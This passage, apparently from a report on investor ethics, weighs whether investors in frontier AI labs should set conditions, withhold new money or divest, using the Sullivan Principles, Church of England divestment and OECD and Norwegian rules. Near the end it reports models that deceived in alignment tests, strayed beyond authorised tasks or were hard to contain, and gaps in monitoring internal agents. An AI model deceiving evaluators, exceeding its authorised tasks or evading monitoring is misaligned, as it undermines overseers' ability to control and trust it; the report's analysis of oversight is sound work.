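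Investors who leave have to admit that the lab will probably carry on and may become less careful. Selling also requires a buyer, so if owning the shares is wrong, selling them helps someone else do wrong. Refusing to buy new shares avoids that problem. Leaving doesn't settle what investors owe for money the lab has already spent, or for the profit they made while they stayed.

Investors who stay have to admit that they are taking part in something they believe may be seriously wrong, even if their intentions are good. They can't justify staying by saying that other investors would replace their money. They also have to accept that staying could stop being justified if the lab behaved badly enough or listened to them too rarely. A justification that held regardless would excuse any accomplice who claimed to be a moderating influence.

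## Using the threat of leaving, with conditions and deadlines

In conditional engagement, an investor decides in advance to stay only on stated terms, and to leave on a set date if the lab hasn't met them. This relies on Hirschman's view that managers listen more to someone who can leave, and the deadline stops the investor from repeatedly finding new reasons to stay. Whether the lab takes notice depends on how much the departure would hurt it and whether its managers believe the investor would leave.

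### How a possible sale can discipline managers

*The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) models a large shareholder who can influence managers only by selling shares, and who learns what the managers have done before other investors do. For example, if the managers have overpaid for another company because they wanted to run it, the shareholder sells while the price is still high. Other investors then suspect bad news and pay less for the shares, so managers whose pay depends on the share price lose money. Managers who expect this may not make the purchase.

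For example, the managers might value running the other company at $3 million, and lose $1 million for each percent that the share price falls. If the large shareholder is certain to sell in response to the purchase, and the sale lowers the price by 5 percent, the managers would lose $5 million and decide against the purchase. If the shareholder has only an even chance of finding out, the managers' expected loss is $2.5 million and they go ahead.

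This threat is believable because the shareholder avoids a loss by carrying it out. An investor who worries about AI often has a less believable threat. A lab that skips safety tests to release a model early may be worth more afterwards, at least for a while, so leaving on principle means giving up a profit. The lab's managers therefore have some reason to doubt that the investor will leave.

The threat can also backfire when managers are considering a step that would help shareholders but be unpleasant for themselves, if everyone can see whether they took it but only the large shareholder knows how much it is worth. Suppose that reorganisations add $10 a share on average, but this one would add only $2. If no shareholder knew this, investors would assume the average and give the managers credit for $10. But a large shareholder who knows the true value will sell at the inflated price, which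 shows other investors that the benefit is small. The managers then get much less credit, so they may decide not to reorganise, and shareholders lose the $2.

The threat of leaving could discourage AI labs from being cautious. Most large shareholders want profit, so they might sell if they heard that a lab was planning a long delay for safety.

Investors can combine the threat of leaving with private talks. *Soft Shareholder Activism* (Levit, 2018) models an investor who can persuade a company but can't force it to act. In the model, the possibility of a public campaign made the talks more productive. The option to leave helped only if the investor's proposal was riskier than carrying on as before, or if campaigning didn't work. At several leading labs, shareholders can't outvote the founders, so the option to leave could be useful.

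One investor's exit may also prompt others. Cvijanovic, Dasgupta and Zachariadis found in *The Wall Street Stampede* that funds whose clients can withdraw their money may follow a well-informed shareholder who exits, which strengthens that shareholder's threat to leave. Funds of this kind can now own Anthropic shares. The effect is probably weaker at private labs, because venture funds usually lock up their clients' money for years.

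### When a lab would give in

A lab that considers only the money should accept an investor's condition if:

(chance the investor leaves if refused − chance it leaves anyway) × cost of losing the investor > cost of the safety measure

A lab gains nothing by giving in to an investor who will leave regardless, so it matters how likely the investor is to stay if the lab agrees. The lab also weighs the measure's drawbacks against any benefit it sees in it, so an investor is most likely to succeed with a measure the lab already partly wants.

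Suppose the hypothetical fund will put $1 billion into the $20 billion round only if the lab gives outside evaluators four weeks with each new model before release. The lab thinks agreeing would cost it $100 million, mostly in delayed sales. It sees a 50 percent chance that the fund will refuse to invest if the lab rejects the condition, and no chance if the lab accepts it.

If the round is short of money, the lab might have to cut its share price by 2 percent to replace the fund. It would then sell 10.18 percent of itself instead of 10 percent, which would cost the existing owners about $370 million. If the round is oversubscribed, another investor takes the fund's place at the same price, and the lab loses perhaps $10 million through extra work and awkward questions.

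| Situation | Cost of losing the investor | Chance of leaving | Expected cost of refusing | Lab's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round short of money | $370 million | 50 percent | $185 million | Accept |
| Round short of money, but the lab suspects a bluff | $370 million | 10 percent | $37 million | Refuse |
| Round oversubscribed | $10 million | 50 percent | $5 million | Refuse |
| Investors with $8 billion act together, and replacing them needs a 10 percent price cut | $2 billion | 50 percent | $1 billion | Accept |

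In the oversubscribed round, the fund could still get something that costs the lab less than $5 million, such as copies of tests it has already run. It could not get a six-month delay in any of these situations if the delay cost several billion dollars. The fund would also share the loss it threatens to cause, because it owns 8 percent of the lab. A price cut that costs the owners $370 million would cost the fund about $30 million.

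The prospect of a public explanation might worry the lab more than losing the fund's money. If the fund's director on the lab's board resigned and gave reasons that cut the lab's $180 billion value by 0.5 percent, the owners would lose $900 million. But a director has a duty to the company and can't use its secrets to bargain. If the public needs to know about a danger, the fund shouldn't agree to keep quiet about it in return for a concession on something else.

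### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971. At his first meeting, an Episcopal bishop proposed that GM leave South Africa, and Sullivan broke with the other directors to support the proposal. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003) reports that it got 1.29 percent of the votes. By 1975 Sullivan had not persuaded any company to withdraw, The Harvard Crimson reported, so he began asking companies to behave better while they stayed.

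Sullivan published his principles in March 1977. Companies that signed them promised to desegregate their workplaces, pay people equally for equal work, train black employees and improve their lives outside work. The principles didn't ask companies to break apartheid laws. At first they also left out recognition of trade unions, apparently because several important companies objected.

Sullivan couldn't punish companies that ignored his code, but American shareholders could. From 1977, Harvard and other universities adopted policies of keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and used Sullivan's code to judge them. State governments followed in the 1980s. About twenty had a divestment law or policy by the end of 1986, according to the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *State Investments with South African Investors* (1986). Many of these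 laws required public funds to sell shares in companies that hadn't signed the code or had received too low a grade.

Companies responded quickly. Seidman counts 78 signatories in 1977 and 112 in 1985, out of about 250 American companies in South Africa. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the signatories every year, and most passed. Seidman notes that studies at the time found little effect of the grades on share prices, which fits the evidence that the boycott hardly hurt companies financially. But head offices wanted to keep universities and pension funds satisfied, and many tied local managers' bonuses to the grade.

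The grades were a poor guide to what was happening in the factories. Arthur D. Little relied on figures from the companies, some of which their auditors had confirmed, and never asked employees about unions. Managers discovered that donations to black communities raised their grades, so they competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances while desegregation and promotion got less attention. Accounts of the spending differ widely. Seidman reports more than $15 million by June 1985, while The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* puts contributions since 1977 at $200 million.

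The share of supervisors who were black, coloured or Asian rose from 3 percent in 1977 to 16 percent in 1993. Seidman found no evidence that signatories to the Sullivan Principles had narrowed the gap between average black and white wages. When black trade unionists were asked about the principles in the mid-1980s, they most often did not recognise the name.

In 1985 Sullivan said he would call on American companies to leave South Africa if apartheid had not ended by May 31, 1987. Three days after that deadline, he asked the nearly 200 that remained to leave within nine months and asked the US government for a trade embargo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. A council of 104 chief executives whose companies had signed the Sullivan Principles opposed the call. Its co-chairman, Allan Murray of Mobil, said they would have to carry out the principles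 without Sullivan.

The deadline was a poor way to bargain with companies because only the South African government could meet it. A company that earned the top grade every year would still have to leave, so the deadline gave managers no new reason to treat their workers better. The government could expect local buyers to take over many of the businesses.

More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before Sullivan's call. They had several reasons besides pressure from shareholders. GM hadn't made a profit there since 1982, unrest was growing, and Congress had passed sanctions in 1986. Mobil stayed until 1989, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) attributed its departure to an American law that in effect taxed such companies twice.

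Some companies barely left. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that GM, IBM and Coca-Cola planned to sell to local owners but stay in the market through licensing and trade agreements, while Kodak would stop supplying the country altogether. The *List of Signatory Companies by Rating Category* shows that GM and IBM held the top grade in October 1985. Time reported that GM planned to finance the sale of its business to its local executives, and that all 3,000 workers were to keep their jobs.

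That June, the political scientist Robert Rotberg assessed the results in *When the dust settles as US companies leave South Africa*, published in The Christian Science Monitor. About 130 companies had left since 1985, often selling cheaply, and the new owners hadn't promised to continue the Sullivan programmes. Black employment had fallen. The government had just won a whites-only election, partly by campaigning against foreign critics. Seidman describes a local manager who raised his company's grade from the bottom to the top. The next day, its American parent announced that it had sold the business, and the new owners told him to stop running it as a charity.

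Rotberg wrote too early to judge the long-term effect. The government released Nelson Mandela in 1990, and South Africa held its first democratic election in 1994. Foreign banks had also refused to renew loans in 1985, and strikes and protests had continued inside the country, so nobody can say with much confidence how much the companies' departure contributed to these changes.

Many critics thought the ten years of engagement had mainly helped the companies. Activists called the code "corporate camouflage", because signatories still paid taxes to the apartheid government and could sell goods to its army. When signatories agreed in December 1984 to lobby against apartheid, Multinational Monitor described the new rule as a public-relations weapon against disinvestment. By 1985, the largest non-racial trade unions were demanding full withdrawal.

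Others thought Sullivan asked too much or gave up too soon. Huber (1984), in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, called the code a "bureaucratic quagmire". Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the chief minister of KwaZulu, deeply regretted the call to leave, according to *Disinvestment the ferment grows*. A 1987 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Leon Sullivan’s Call Strengthens the Anti-Apartheid Movement*, supported withdrawal but accepted that the code had materially improved the lives of thousands of black workers, though it had not helped millions of others.

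Seidman argues that companies accepted the code, and then stricter versions of it, only because activists kept demanding that they leave altogether. If so, engagement achieved something here because leaving was a real possibility. But it produced only changes that raised a company's grade.

### The Church of England's test for oil companies

The Church of England set conditions that the companies themselves could meet, at least in principle. In July 2018 its General Synod, the church's national assembly, voted 347 to 4 for a motion on climate change (Church of England, *Electronic voting results for Item 11*, 2018). The Synod urged the church's investing bodies to press companies hard and, from 2020, to start selling shares in those that weren't taking the move to a low-carbon economy seriously. By 2023, these bodies were to have sold their shares in every fossil-fuel company that they judged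 unprepared to align with the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. They would use data from the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), which the church had helped to found and which tracks companies' climate plans.

The diocese of Oxford wanted a final deadline of 2020, arguing in the Church of England's *Intensifying Engagement and Disinvestment in Fossil Fuel Companies* (2018) that the earlier date would give the investing bodies more authority. Bishop David Walker said that leaving too early would take the pressure off companies, according to CleanTechnica's *Church Of England To Divest From Companies Unaligned With Paris Agreement* (2018). He preferred 2023 because it gave engagement time to work and matched the timetable of Climate Action 100+, through which investors with $30 trillion were jointly pressing large emitters.

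The Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's endowment, excluded 20 large oil and gas companies in 2021. In June 2023 they excluded the remaining 11, including BP, ExxonMobil and Shell (Church of England, 2023). The church's Pensions Board also divested. The investing bodies acknowledged that some companies had made significant progress, but none had met the 2023 standard (Church of England, 2023).

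By 2023 the Pensions Board had tightened that standard. The motion's test for leaving was "well below 2°C", but the Board was now comparing companies' short-, medium- and long-term targets with a 1.5°C limit. Companies had some warning, because the motion had also welcomed efforts towards 1.5°C. But an investor who tightens a condition before the deadline gives a company a reason to doubt that complying will be enough.

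The bargaining test helps explain the poor result. The Pensions Board most recently held £1.35 million of Shell's shares and debt, according to the Church of England, while Shell was worth more than £150 billion. To pass, Shell would have had to change the business that earned most of its profits. The members of Climate Action 100+ had far more money but hadn't promised to sell on the same date. The church's exit had no obvious effect on Shell, which weakened one of its carbon targets the following March.

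Campaigners had wanted the church to divest earlier. In 2018 the Christian group Operation Noah welcomed the final notice to oil companies but urged churches to divest "sooner rather than later", Independent Catholic News reported. Six days before the 2023 announcement, more than 200 clergy signed a letter calling for divestment, according to Ecojesuit's *Church of England divests and stops investments in oil and gas companies* (2023). Hazlewood (2023) reported that Greenpeace said the church had clearly lost faith after years of trying to change the companies from within.

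Every company failed, which supports these critics. But the church's engagement also produced a useful tool, TPI, which investors with over $50 trillion in assets now use, according to Episcopal News Service's *Two Church of England investment bodies announce they will divest from fossil* (2023). The deadline also made the church leave. Without it, the investing bodies could have pointed to some companies' progress and stayed for another five years.

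### What makes a condition usable

An outsider should be able to check whether the lab has met the condition. Arthur D. Little relied on what companies reported about themselves, and the signatories paid for its work. TPI's assessments were better because other investors could look at the same results. "Take safety more seriously" is useless as a condition for a lab, since the lab and the investor could disagree indefinitely about whether the lab had met it.

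The lab also has to be able to meet the condition by itself. An investor who threatens to leave unless governments sign a treaty on AI repeats Sullivan's mistake. The investor could reasonably ask the lab to publicly support a particular bill, because the lab controls what it says.

A deadline makes it harder for either side to put off the decision. It should give the lab enough time to meet the conditions, but fall before the investor's last payment.

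Several investors should make the same demand and promise the same response if the lab refuses, since $8 billion would be harder to replace than $1 billion. After taking legal advice on competition and disclosure rules, they could sign an agreement not to fund the round unless the lab accepts the terms.

### Three sample conditions for a frontier lab

The hypothetical fund might consider these conditions:

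| Condition | How outsiders would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| From June 30, 2027, an outside evaluator gets four weeks with each new frontier model before release and may publish its findings | Look for the report on release day | The lab could use the model internally for months first |
| By June 30, 2027, the lab publishes the test results that would make it stop training, and it gives 60 days' public notice before weakening this rule | Read the rule and any notices | The lab can still weaken the rule |
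| The lab spends at least 10 percent of its research computing power on safety each quarter | An auditor publishes the figure | The lab can relabel ordinary research as safety work |

The evaluation is probably the best of these. The lab should be able to remove only details that would help an attacker, and it shouldn't be able to dismiss an evaluator for an unfavourable report. The condition should require publication but not a good result, because an evaluator whose verdict decides a $1 billion payment will face pressure to approve the model. The fund could deal with the main weakness by having the four-week period start before the lab's own staff begin to use the model widely. Anthropic already gives METR the same access as its own employees, so an investor in Anthropic would need to ask for whatever that arrangement lacks.

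In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The notice period would have given investors and employees who had relied on the promise two months to object or leave first, though it wouldn't have stopped the company.

The spending target has the same fault as Sullivan's grades, even though having a number makes it look firm. Companies in South Africa learned to spend money on whatever raised their grades, and a lab could meet the target by counting work that makes its products more reliable. The fund would do better to leave this condition out than to use its influence on it.

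The fund could put the other two conditions in its investment contract and pay in stages, as AMD did at Anthropic. It might pay $500 million when the round closes and the rest after the evaluator publishes its first report.

### Why a threat can be hard to carry out

Investors who held shares before a listing usually have to promise not to sell for a period afterwards, often 180 days, so they can't credibly threaten to sell during this lock-up. Shares in a private lab can be just as hard to sell, especially if the stake is worth billions. Investors can avoid both problems by threatening to stay out of the next funding round, though this only works if there will be one.

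Pension funds and other trustees must also consider the people whose money they manage. In 1985 North Carolina's treasury staff opposed a bill to sell shares and bonds in companies with South African business. In a memo, which the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission reprinted, they cited an argument that trustees who sell for non-business reasons may breach their duty. They estimated trading costs at $14 million and said the state would need another $406 million of bonds to keep the same income. The second figure greatly overstates the loss, because the state would have owned the extra bonds. By March 1986 the staff had cut their estimate of trading costs to about $6 million.

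Trustees can reduce this problem by choosing conditions that also protect the investment's value, and by recording their reasons before they make the threat. Good security at a lab, for example, protects shareholders as well as everyone else. Trustees will find it harder to enforce a condition that would clearly lower returns, unless the law or their beneficiaries allow them to accept the loss.

Professional fund managers may hesitate to sell out of self-interest, because selling may look like admitting a bad choice. Dasgupta and Piacentino's model in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* shows that the threat of exit loses credibility when managers compete for clients' money. In the model, managers with more of their own money in the fund can use the threat more successfully.

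Once an investor has left a lab completely, they can no longer threaten to leave. Sullivan's code lost much of its force after he abandoned it, even though many companies said they would continue to follow it. Refusing to invest in a single funding round doesn't use up the threat, and leaving one lab may make an investor's threats to other labs more believable.

If an investor stays after the lab misses a deadline, the lab will probably ignore the next one. But the investor might not want to give up a valuable seat just because an evaluator's report came out ten days late. The contract could allow one 30-day extension and name someone other than the fund's managers to decide whether the lab has met the condition.

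## When an investor is obliged to leave, and how

Most investors in AI labs have no contract whose conditions and deadline settle when to leave, so they have to judge for themselves when staying has become wrong. The United Nations, the OECD and the Norwegian state have written rules for companies or investors facing the same choice over other harms, such as forced labour and pollution.

### What the UN and the OECD expect

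Principle 19 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) covers companies whose business partners harm people. Such a company should use whatever leverage it has over the partner. If it has too little, it should seek more, for example by offering incentives or acting with other companies. If it can't get more, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself hurt people.

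Under the commentary to Principle 19, a company should also weigh how much it depends on the relationship and how severe the harm is. The more severe the harm, the sooner the company needs to see an improvement before deciding whether to leave. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and has to accept any damage to its reputation or finances.

Under the UN principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Human extinction would be the worst on all three counts. An investor who takes that danger seriously should therefore give a lab much less time to change than it would give a clothing company that underpays its workers. However, the principles fit visible harms, such as child labour in a factory, better than disputed risks.

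The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adapted this approach for pension funds and other institutional investors in 2017. In simplified form, its advice depends on two things:

| | The investor has leverage | The investor lacks leverage |
|---|---|---|
| It can do without the holding | Try to reduce the harm, and leave if that fails | Look for leverage, and consider leaving if there is none |
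| The holding is crucial to it | Try to reduce the harm, and seek more leverage if that fails | Seek leverage; if that fails, consider leaving, or show what it has tried and accept the consequences of staying |

A single company is rarely crucial to a fund that owns thousands, but SoftBank could reasonably call OpenAI crucial. The OECD regarded selling as a last resort in most cases, but accepted that investors might sell sooner over the most severe harms, or refuse from the start to own certain kinds of company, such as makers of cluster weapons.

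The OECD also distinguished investors who contribute to a harm from those linked to it only through their shares. Most minority shareholders are only linked, so they should use their leverage but don't have to repair the damage. An investor with a larger stake who steers management towards the harm may be contributing, and should stop and help repair the damage. The hypothetical fund is probably only linked to its lab's conduct at present. If its director argued for releasing a model that evaluators had warned against, the fund would be much closer to contributing.

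Two complaints that governments heard under OECD rules suggest that pressure from investors can work. One concerned Mylan, a drug company whose product American prisons could use in lethal injections. In 2016 the Dutch office handling the complaint concluded that Mylan's conduct had improved, apparently because some investors had talked to the company and others had left. In the other case, the oil company Soco agreed in 2014 to stop exploring in Virunga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while its investors pressed it and a British office mediated. Both companies could comply without giving up their main business, but that would be much harder for a lab whose investors asked it to stop training frontier models.

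In January 2026 the OECD approved guidance specifically on AI, which covers developers, venture capital firms and other funders. The OECD (2026) notes that early investors often have leverage because they help shape a company's plans. It suggests raising concerns privately, working with other investors and filing shareholder resolutions. If these fail, investors could vote against directors or, where their mandates allow it, sell. The OECD also suggests that investors who sell because a company has failed to look for and deal with risks should make the sale public.

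The OECD warns that customers and other partners may find it difficult or impossible to leave the few developers of general-purpose AI. That is a problem for a business that runs on one lab's models, but a venture fund can manage without the lab's shares. As an example of successful engagement, the OECD cites a coalition of investors that contacted 44 technology companies with no published principles on AI. This helped persuade 14 more companies to publish some, though publishing principles is a small step for a company.

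The guidance is voluntary, and OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, was disappointed that it leaves out many of AI's risks to people and the environment. The guidance also gives investors no test for deciding when they have reached the last resort. But if serious harm is imminent or already happening, it does advise developers to halt development and deployment responsibly until they can manage the risk. An investor could treat a lab's failure to do this as grounds for leaving.

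### Norway's "unacceptable risk" rule

Norway has come closer to making exit a duty. Its Government Pension Fund Global, or Oil Fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The fund has aimed to avoid any company that poses an "unacceptable risk" of contributing to serious breaches of ethical standards. An independent Council on Ethics would investigate a company and recommend a measure, and Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, would decide.

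The rule is based on expected future harm, so the fund can keep a company that behaved badly but has since reformed, and can exclude one before the harm happens. This suits AI better than a rule that requires proof of past wrongdoing, because proof of an AI catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

In November 2025, however, Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg won a parliamentary majority for pausing the work of the council, which had been examining companies with links to Israel's war in Gaza. The government feared that the rules could force the fund to sell large American technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Under the interim rules, the fund can't exclude any company on ethical grounds, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Former council member Cecilie Hellestveit thinks the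 pause has reduced Norway's power to promote ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*).

Norway had a rule that could oblige its huge investment fund to sell shares, but set the rule aside when it threatened some of the fund's largest holdings. A similar rule about dangerous AI would affect the same companies.

A government committee appointed that month delivered its review on October 15, 2026, according to the committee's official page, Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). The committee proposed keeping the "unacceptable risk" standard, but the council would no longer recommend what to do about a company. Norges Bank would decide, and would normally try to influence the company before excluding it. It would still publish its reasons for each exclusion.

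Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones. The bank knows the companies and may be a good judge of whether talking to them will help. But it also has to earn a good return, which gives it a reason to keep talking rather than sell a profitable holding.

The fund also bans some companies for what they make, regardless of how they behave. Its ban on makers of nuclear weapons is its nearest equivalent to a rule about human extinction. The committee would exempt companies based in allies of Norway that are recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway depends on NATO's nuclear deterrent but can't invest in the companies behind it, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Fawzi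 Warsame, leader of the Labour Party's youth organisation, answered that Norway can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity. The government planned to consult on the committee's report before making its own proposal.

### When an investor's influence is spent

None of these standards sets a point at which an investor must leave an AI lab. One possible test is whether the investor still has any influence, because an investor who justifies staying on those grounds loses that justification once the lab stops listening.

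The investor needs a way to tell when this has happened. Suppose the hypothetical fund's managers start by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the lab listens to them. A lab that listens would grant 40 percent of their requests, and one that doesn't would grant 5 percent for reasons of its own. The chance that the lab listens falls to 39 percent after one refusal, 20 percent after three in a row, and 9 percent after five. The managers would need to ask for things that matter, because a lab can easily grant trivial requests to keep an investor happy.

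The best objection is that an investor may still have influence it hasn't used. Helen Toner had been on OpenAI's board for about two years when her vote helped to remove Sam Altman. If the fund estimates a 5 percent chance each year that its director could decide a vote, the chance of at least one such vote in five years is about 23 percent. This is a good reason to keep a board seat even if the lab has ignored the director so far, but a poor reason to keep a small shareholding without votes. The objection is also weaker if the other directors vote as a bloc. On a board of seven, the fund's director decides a vote only if the other six split evenly, so waiting for a close vote is pointless if those six always vote together.

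### When the lab crosses a stated line

An investor can decide in advance which acts by a lab would lead it to divest, such as hiding test results from the lab's own board or releasing a model after an outside evaluator has warned in writing that it is dangerous. Writing these conditions down makes it harder to find excuses for staying later, as the Church of England's deadline for oil companies showed.

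But leaving when the lab crosses a line the investor has set may be the worst thing to do, because a lab that has just released a dangerous model needs sceptical directors more than before. The investor may also have drawn the line badly, since a lab can have a good reason to break a rule written three years earlier, when the technology was different.

As a partial answer, the fund could respond to a crossed line with a fixed procedure instead of an immediate sale. It could stop all new money the same day, give the lab 60 days to reverse its decision, and leave if the lab doesn't. The fund would have to leave faster if its director could stay only by helping with the wrong, for instance by voting to conceal it. Investors can also move their own lines, as Norway may do with nuclear weapons. The fund could make moving its line more embarrassing by publishing it and asking an outsider to judge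 whether the lab has crossed it.

### When the money does more harm than the voice prevents

The most direct test compares the harm done by an investor's money with the harm its voice prevents. For the hypothetical fund, suppose the managers make these estimates:

- The lab has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one more year of preparation would cut that risk by a fifth.
- Joining the round gives the lab about five and a half days of extra spending, as in the earlier example where others would replace 70 percent of the fund's money. If the lab reaches dangerous capabilities that much sooner, the risk rises by 60 in a million (5.5/365 × 20 percent × 2 percent).
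- The fund's presence reassures recruits and officials enough to add another 20 in a million, whether or not it joins the round.
- If the fund's director changed one important safety decision, the lab's risk would fall by a twentieth, or 1,000 in a million.
- The director would be 30 percent less likely to succeed if the fund refused to join the round.

The result depends heavily on how likely the director is to change that decision. The table shows the change in the risk of catastrophe, per million, compared with selling everything.

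| Chance of changing the decision if the fund joins | Join the round, keep the seat | Refuse new money, keep the seat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 170 lower | 155 lower | Join |
| 10 percent | 20 lower | 50 lower | Refuse, but keep the seat |
| 5 percent | 30 higher | 15 lower | Refuse, but keep the seat |
| 1 percent | 70 higher | 13 higher | Sell |

Joining is best only if the chance is above 20 percent, and selling is best if it is below about 3 percent. In between, the fund should refuse to put in new money but keep its seat. The 18 percent success rate that Dimson and colleagues found at ordinary companies would fall in this range, though a lower figure may be more realistic for a frontier lab.

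The 2 percent estimate hardly affects the choice. It multiplies every number in the table, so someone who thought the risk was 20 percent would rank the options in the same order. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree about what the fund should do.

The answer also depends on how the lab would use a lead over its rivals. The fund's managers think this lab is somewhat more careful than the others. If it would use its lead to make AI safer, the extra five and a half days could reduce the total risk instead of increasing it. If those days reduced the risk by the same 60 in a million, joining would be the best choice in every row. A manager who wants to invest can therefore justify it just by having a high opinion of the lab.

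The main objection to the test is that every figure is a guess, and the people guessing stand to make money from one of the answers. The managers could limit the problem by recording their estimates before each round and lowering their estimate of the chance of success whenever the lab turns them down. Someone who thinks complicity is wrong in itself would also object that the calculation leaves out the wrong of taking part.

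### When staying means deceiving people

An investor may be able to stay only by misleading others. Suppose the fund's managers have told recruits and other investors that they check the lab's safety tests and are satisfied. The lab then fails an important test and asks the managers to keep saying so. People would take jobs or invest because of a statement the managers know is false. The benefits of staying do little to excuse this, because the people deceived might otherwise have pressed the lab themselves. A director of a company about to list in the United States also faces legal risk, since directors sign the registration statement and investors can sue them if it is misleading.

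Deception is hard to define here because every director keeps secrets. If keeping quiet about a bad test result counted as deception, no honest person could serve on a lab's board, and the labs would lose their most scrupulous directors. But a careful person can mislead without lying, so hardly anyone would violate a standard that prohibited only outright lies.

A reasonable middle position is that silence deceives people who are relying on the investor to speak. The fund invited that reliance by vouching for the lab, so it has to withdraw the assurance once it is no longer true. A pension fund that never vouched for anyone has much less to correct. Withdrawing the assurance may be enough, since the fund can say "we can no longer vouch for the lab's testing" without revealing a secret result. If the lab won't let it say even that, the fund has to leave.

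### Warning signs and reassurances in 2026

Anthropic probably crossed a line for some investors in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anyone who had invested because of that promise had good reason to refuse to invest more. Those who bought shares at the November listing knew that Anthropic had already dropped it.

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in its amended registration statement that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and had not observed a large enough effect from current ones. Reaching the threshold doesn't break a promise, and announcing it early is better than waiting for proof. An investor should be more concerned about whether Anthropic has the safeguards that the policy requires at that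 point, because going on without them would break its own commitment.

METR's findings that month are more troubling. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This may have been an honest mistake, but an investor who had repeated the risk report's conclusions should have corrected them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A director could ask to read that evidence, though the public can't.

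Two weeks later, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

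Outsiders can't tell from the report how many employees are worried or how serious the test failures were. An investor with a board seat can find out, so it has a duty to ask straight away. Its director could request the containment results, a list of who may use the models internally, and a private meeting with the safety staff. If the lab refused, the investor would have good evidence that it no longer had influence. If the results confirmed the report and the lab kept training more powerful models, many investors would consider that grounds for leaving.

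OpenAI gave investors some reassurance when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A lab that ignored its safety tests would probably not give up a planned release over them, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously than a policy document would be. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so an investor should ask whether the company fixed the cause of the deception or only trained the model until it passed the tests.

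Outside evaluators now work inside both companies. METR has six people with employee-like access at Anthropic, which can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements have already been useful. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when its tests began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

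The evaluators can't stop a release, however, so their presence is reassuring only if the lab acts on what they find. Their presence also means an investor needs its director less as a source of information. That weakens one argument for staying, although the director, unlike the evaluators, still has a vote.

### Refusing new money while keeping the seat

Declining to invest more while keeping the board seat is likely to be right for an investor that has some influence but doubts that this influence justifies giving the lab another $1 billion. The OECD's standards allow for such intermediate steps, including suspending a relationship while trying to reduce the harm. The investor should say publicly why it has refused. Otherwise its presence may continue to reassure people, and the lab can tell them that the fund ran out of cash.

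This option may not last, because investors' contracts often tie a board seat to a minimum holding. If the minimum is 5 percent and each round the fund declines dilutes its stake by a tenth, its 8 percent stake would fall to 5.2 percent after four rounds and 4.7 percent after the fifth, when it would lose its seat. The fund could keep the seat longer by buying existing shares from other shareholders.

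An investor that can't speak honestly while serving as a director can instead resign the seat and keep the shares, as long as resigning lets it correct what it has told people. This is harder to defend as a long-term position, because the investor loses its board vote and its access to information but still has a financial reason to hope the lab does well.

### Whom to sell to

The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, defines responsible disengagement as withdrawing in a way that identifies, prevents and reduces the effects on people's rights. The Initiative was concerned with supply chain workers, who may lose their jobs when a foreign buyer leaves. When an investor leaves an AI lab, the people most exposed are staff who relied on the investor's board director to pass on their concerns, and everyone else if the next owner is more reckless. Before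 leaving, the director should tell those staff whom they can approach instead and record any unresolved concerns in the board's records.

Selling on a stock exchange is simple, but the seller can't choose who gets the votes. In a private sale, the fund could look for a foundation or another investor worried about AI and ask for a written promise to support outside evaluations. Such a buyer might not have $14.4 billion, and a fund that manages other people's money may not be allowed to accept a much lower price. If the contract permits, the fund could still sell that buyer the board seat's rights and enough shares to support them, and sell the rest to the highest bidder.

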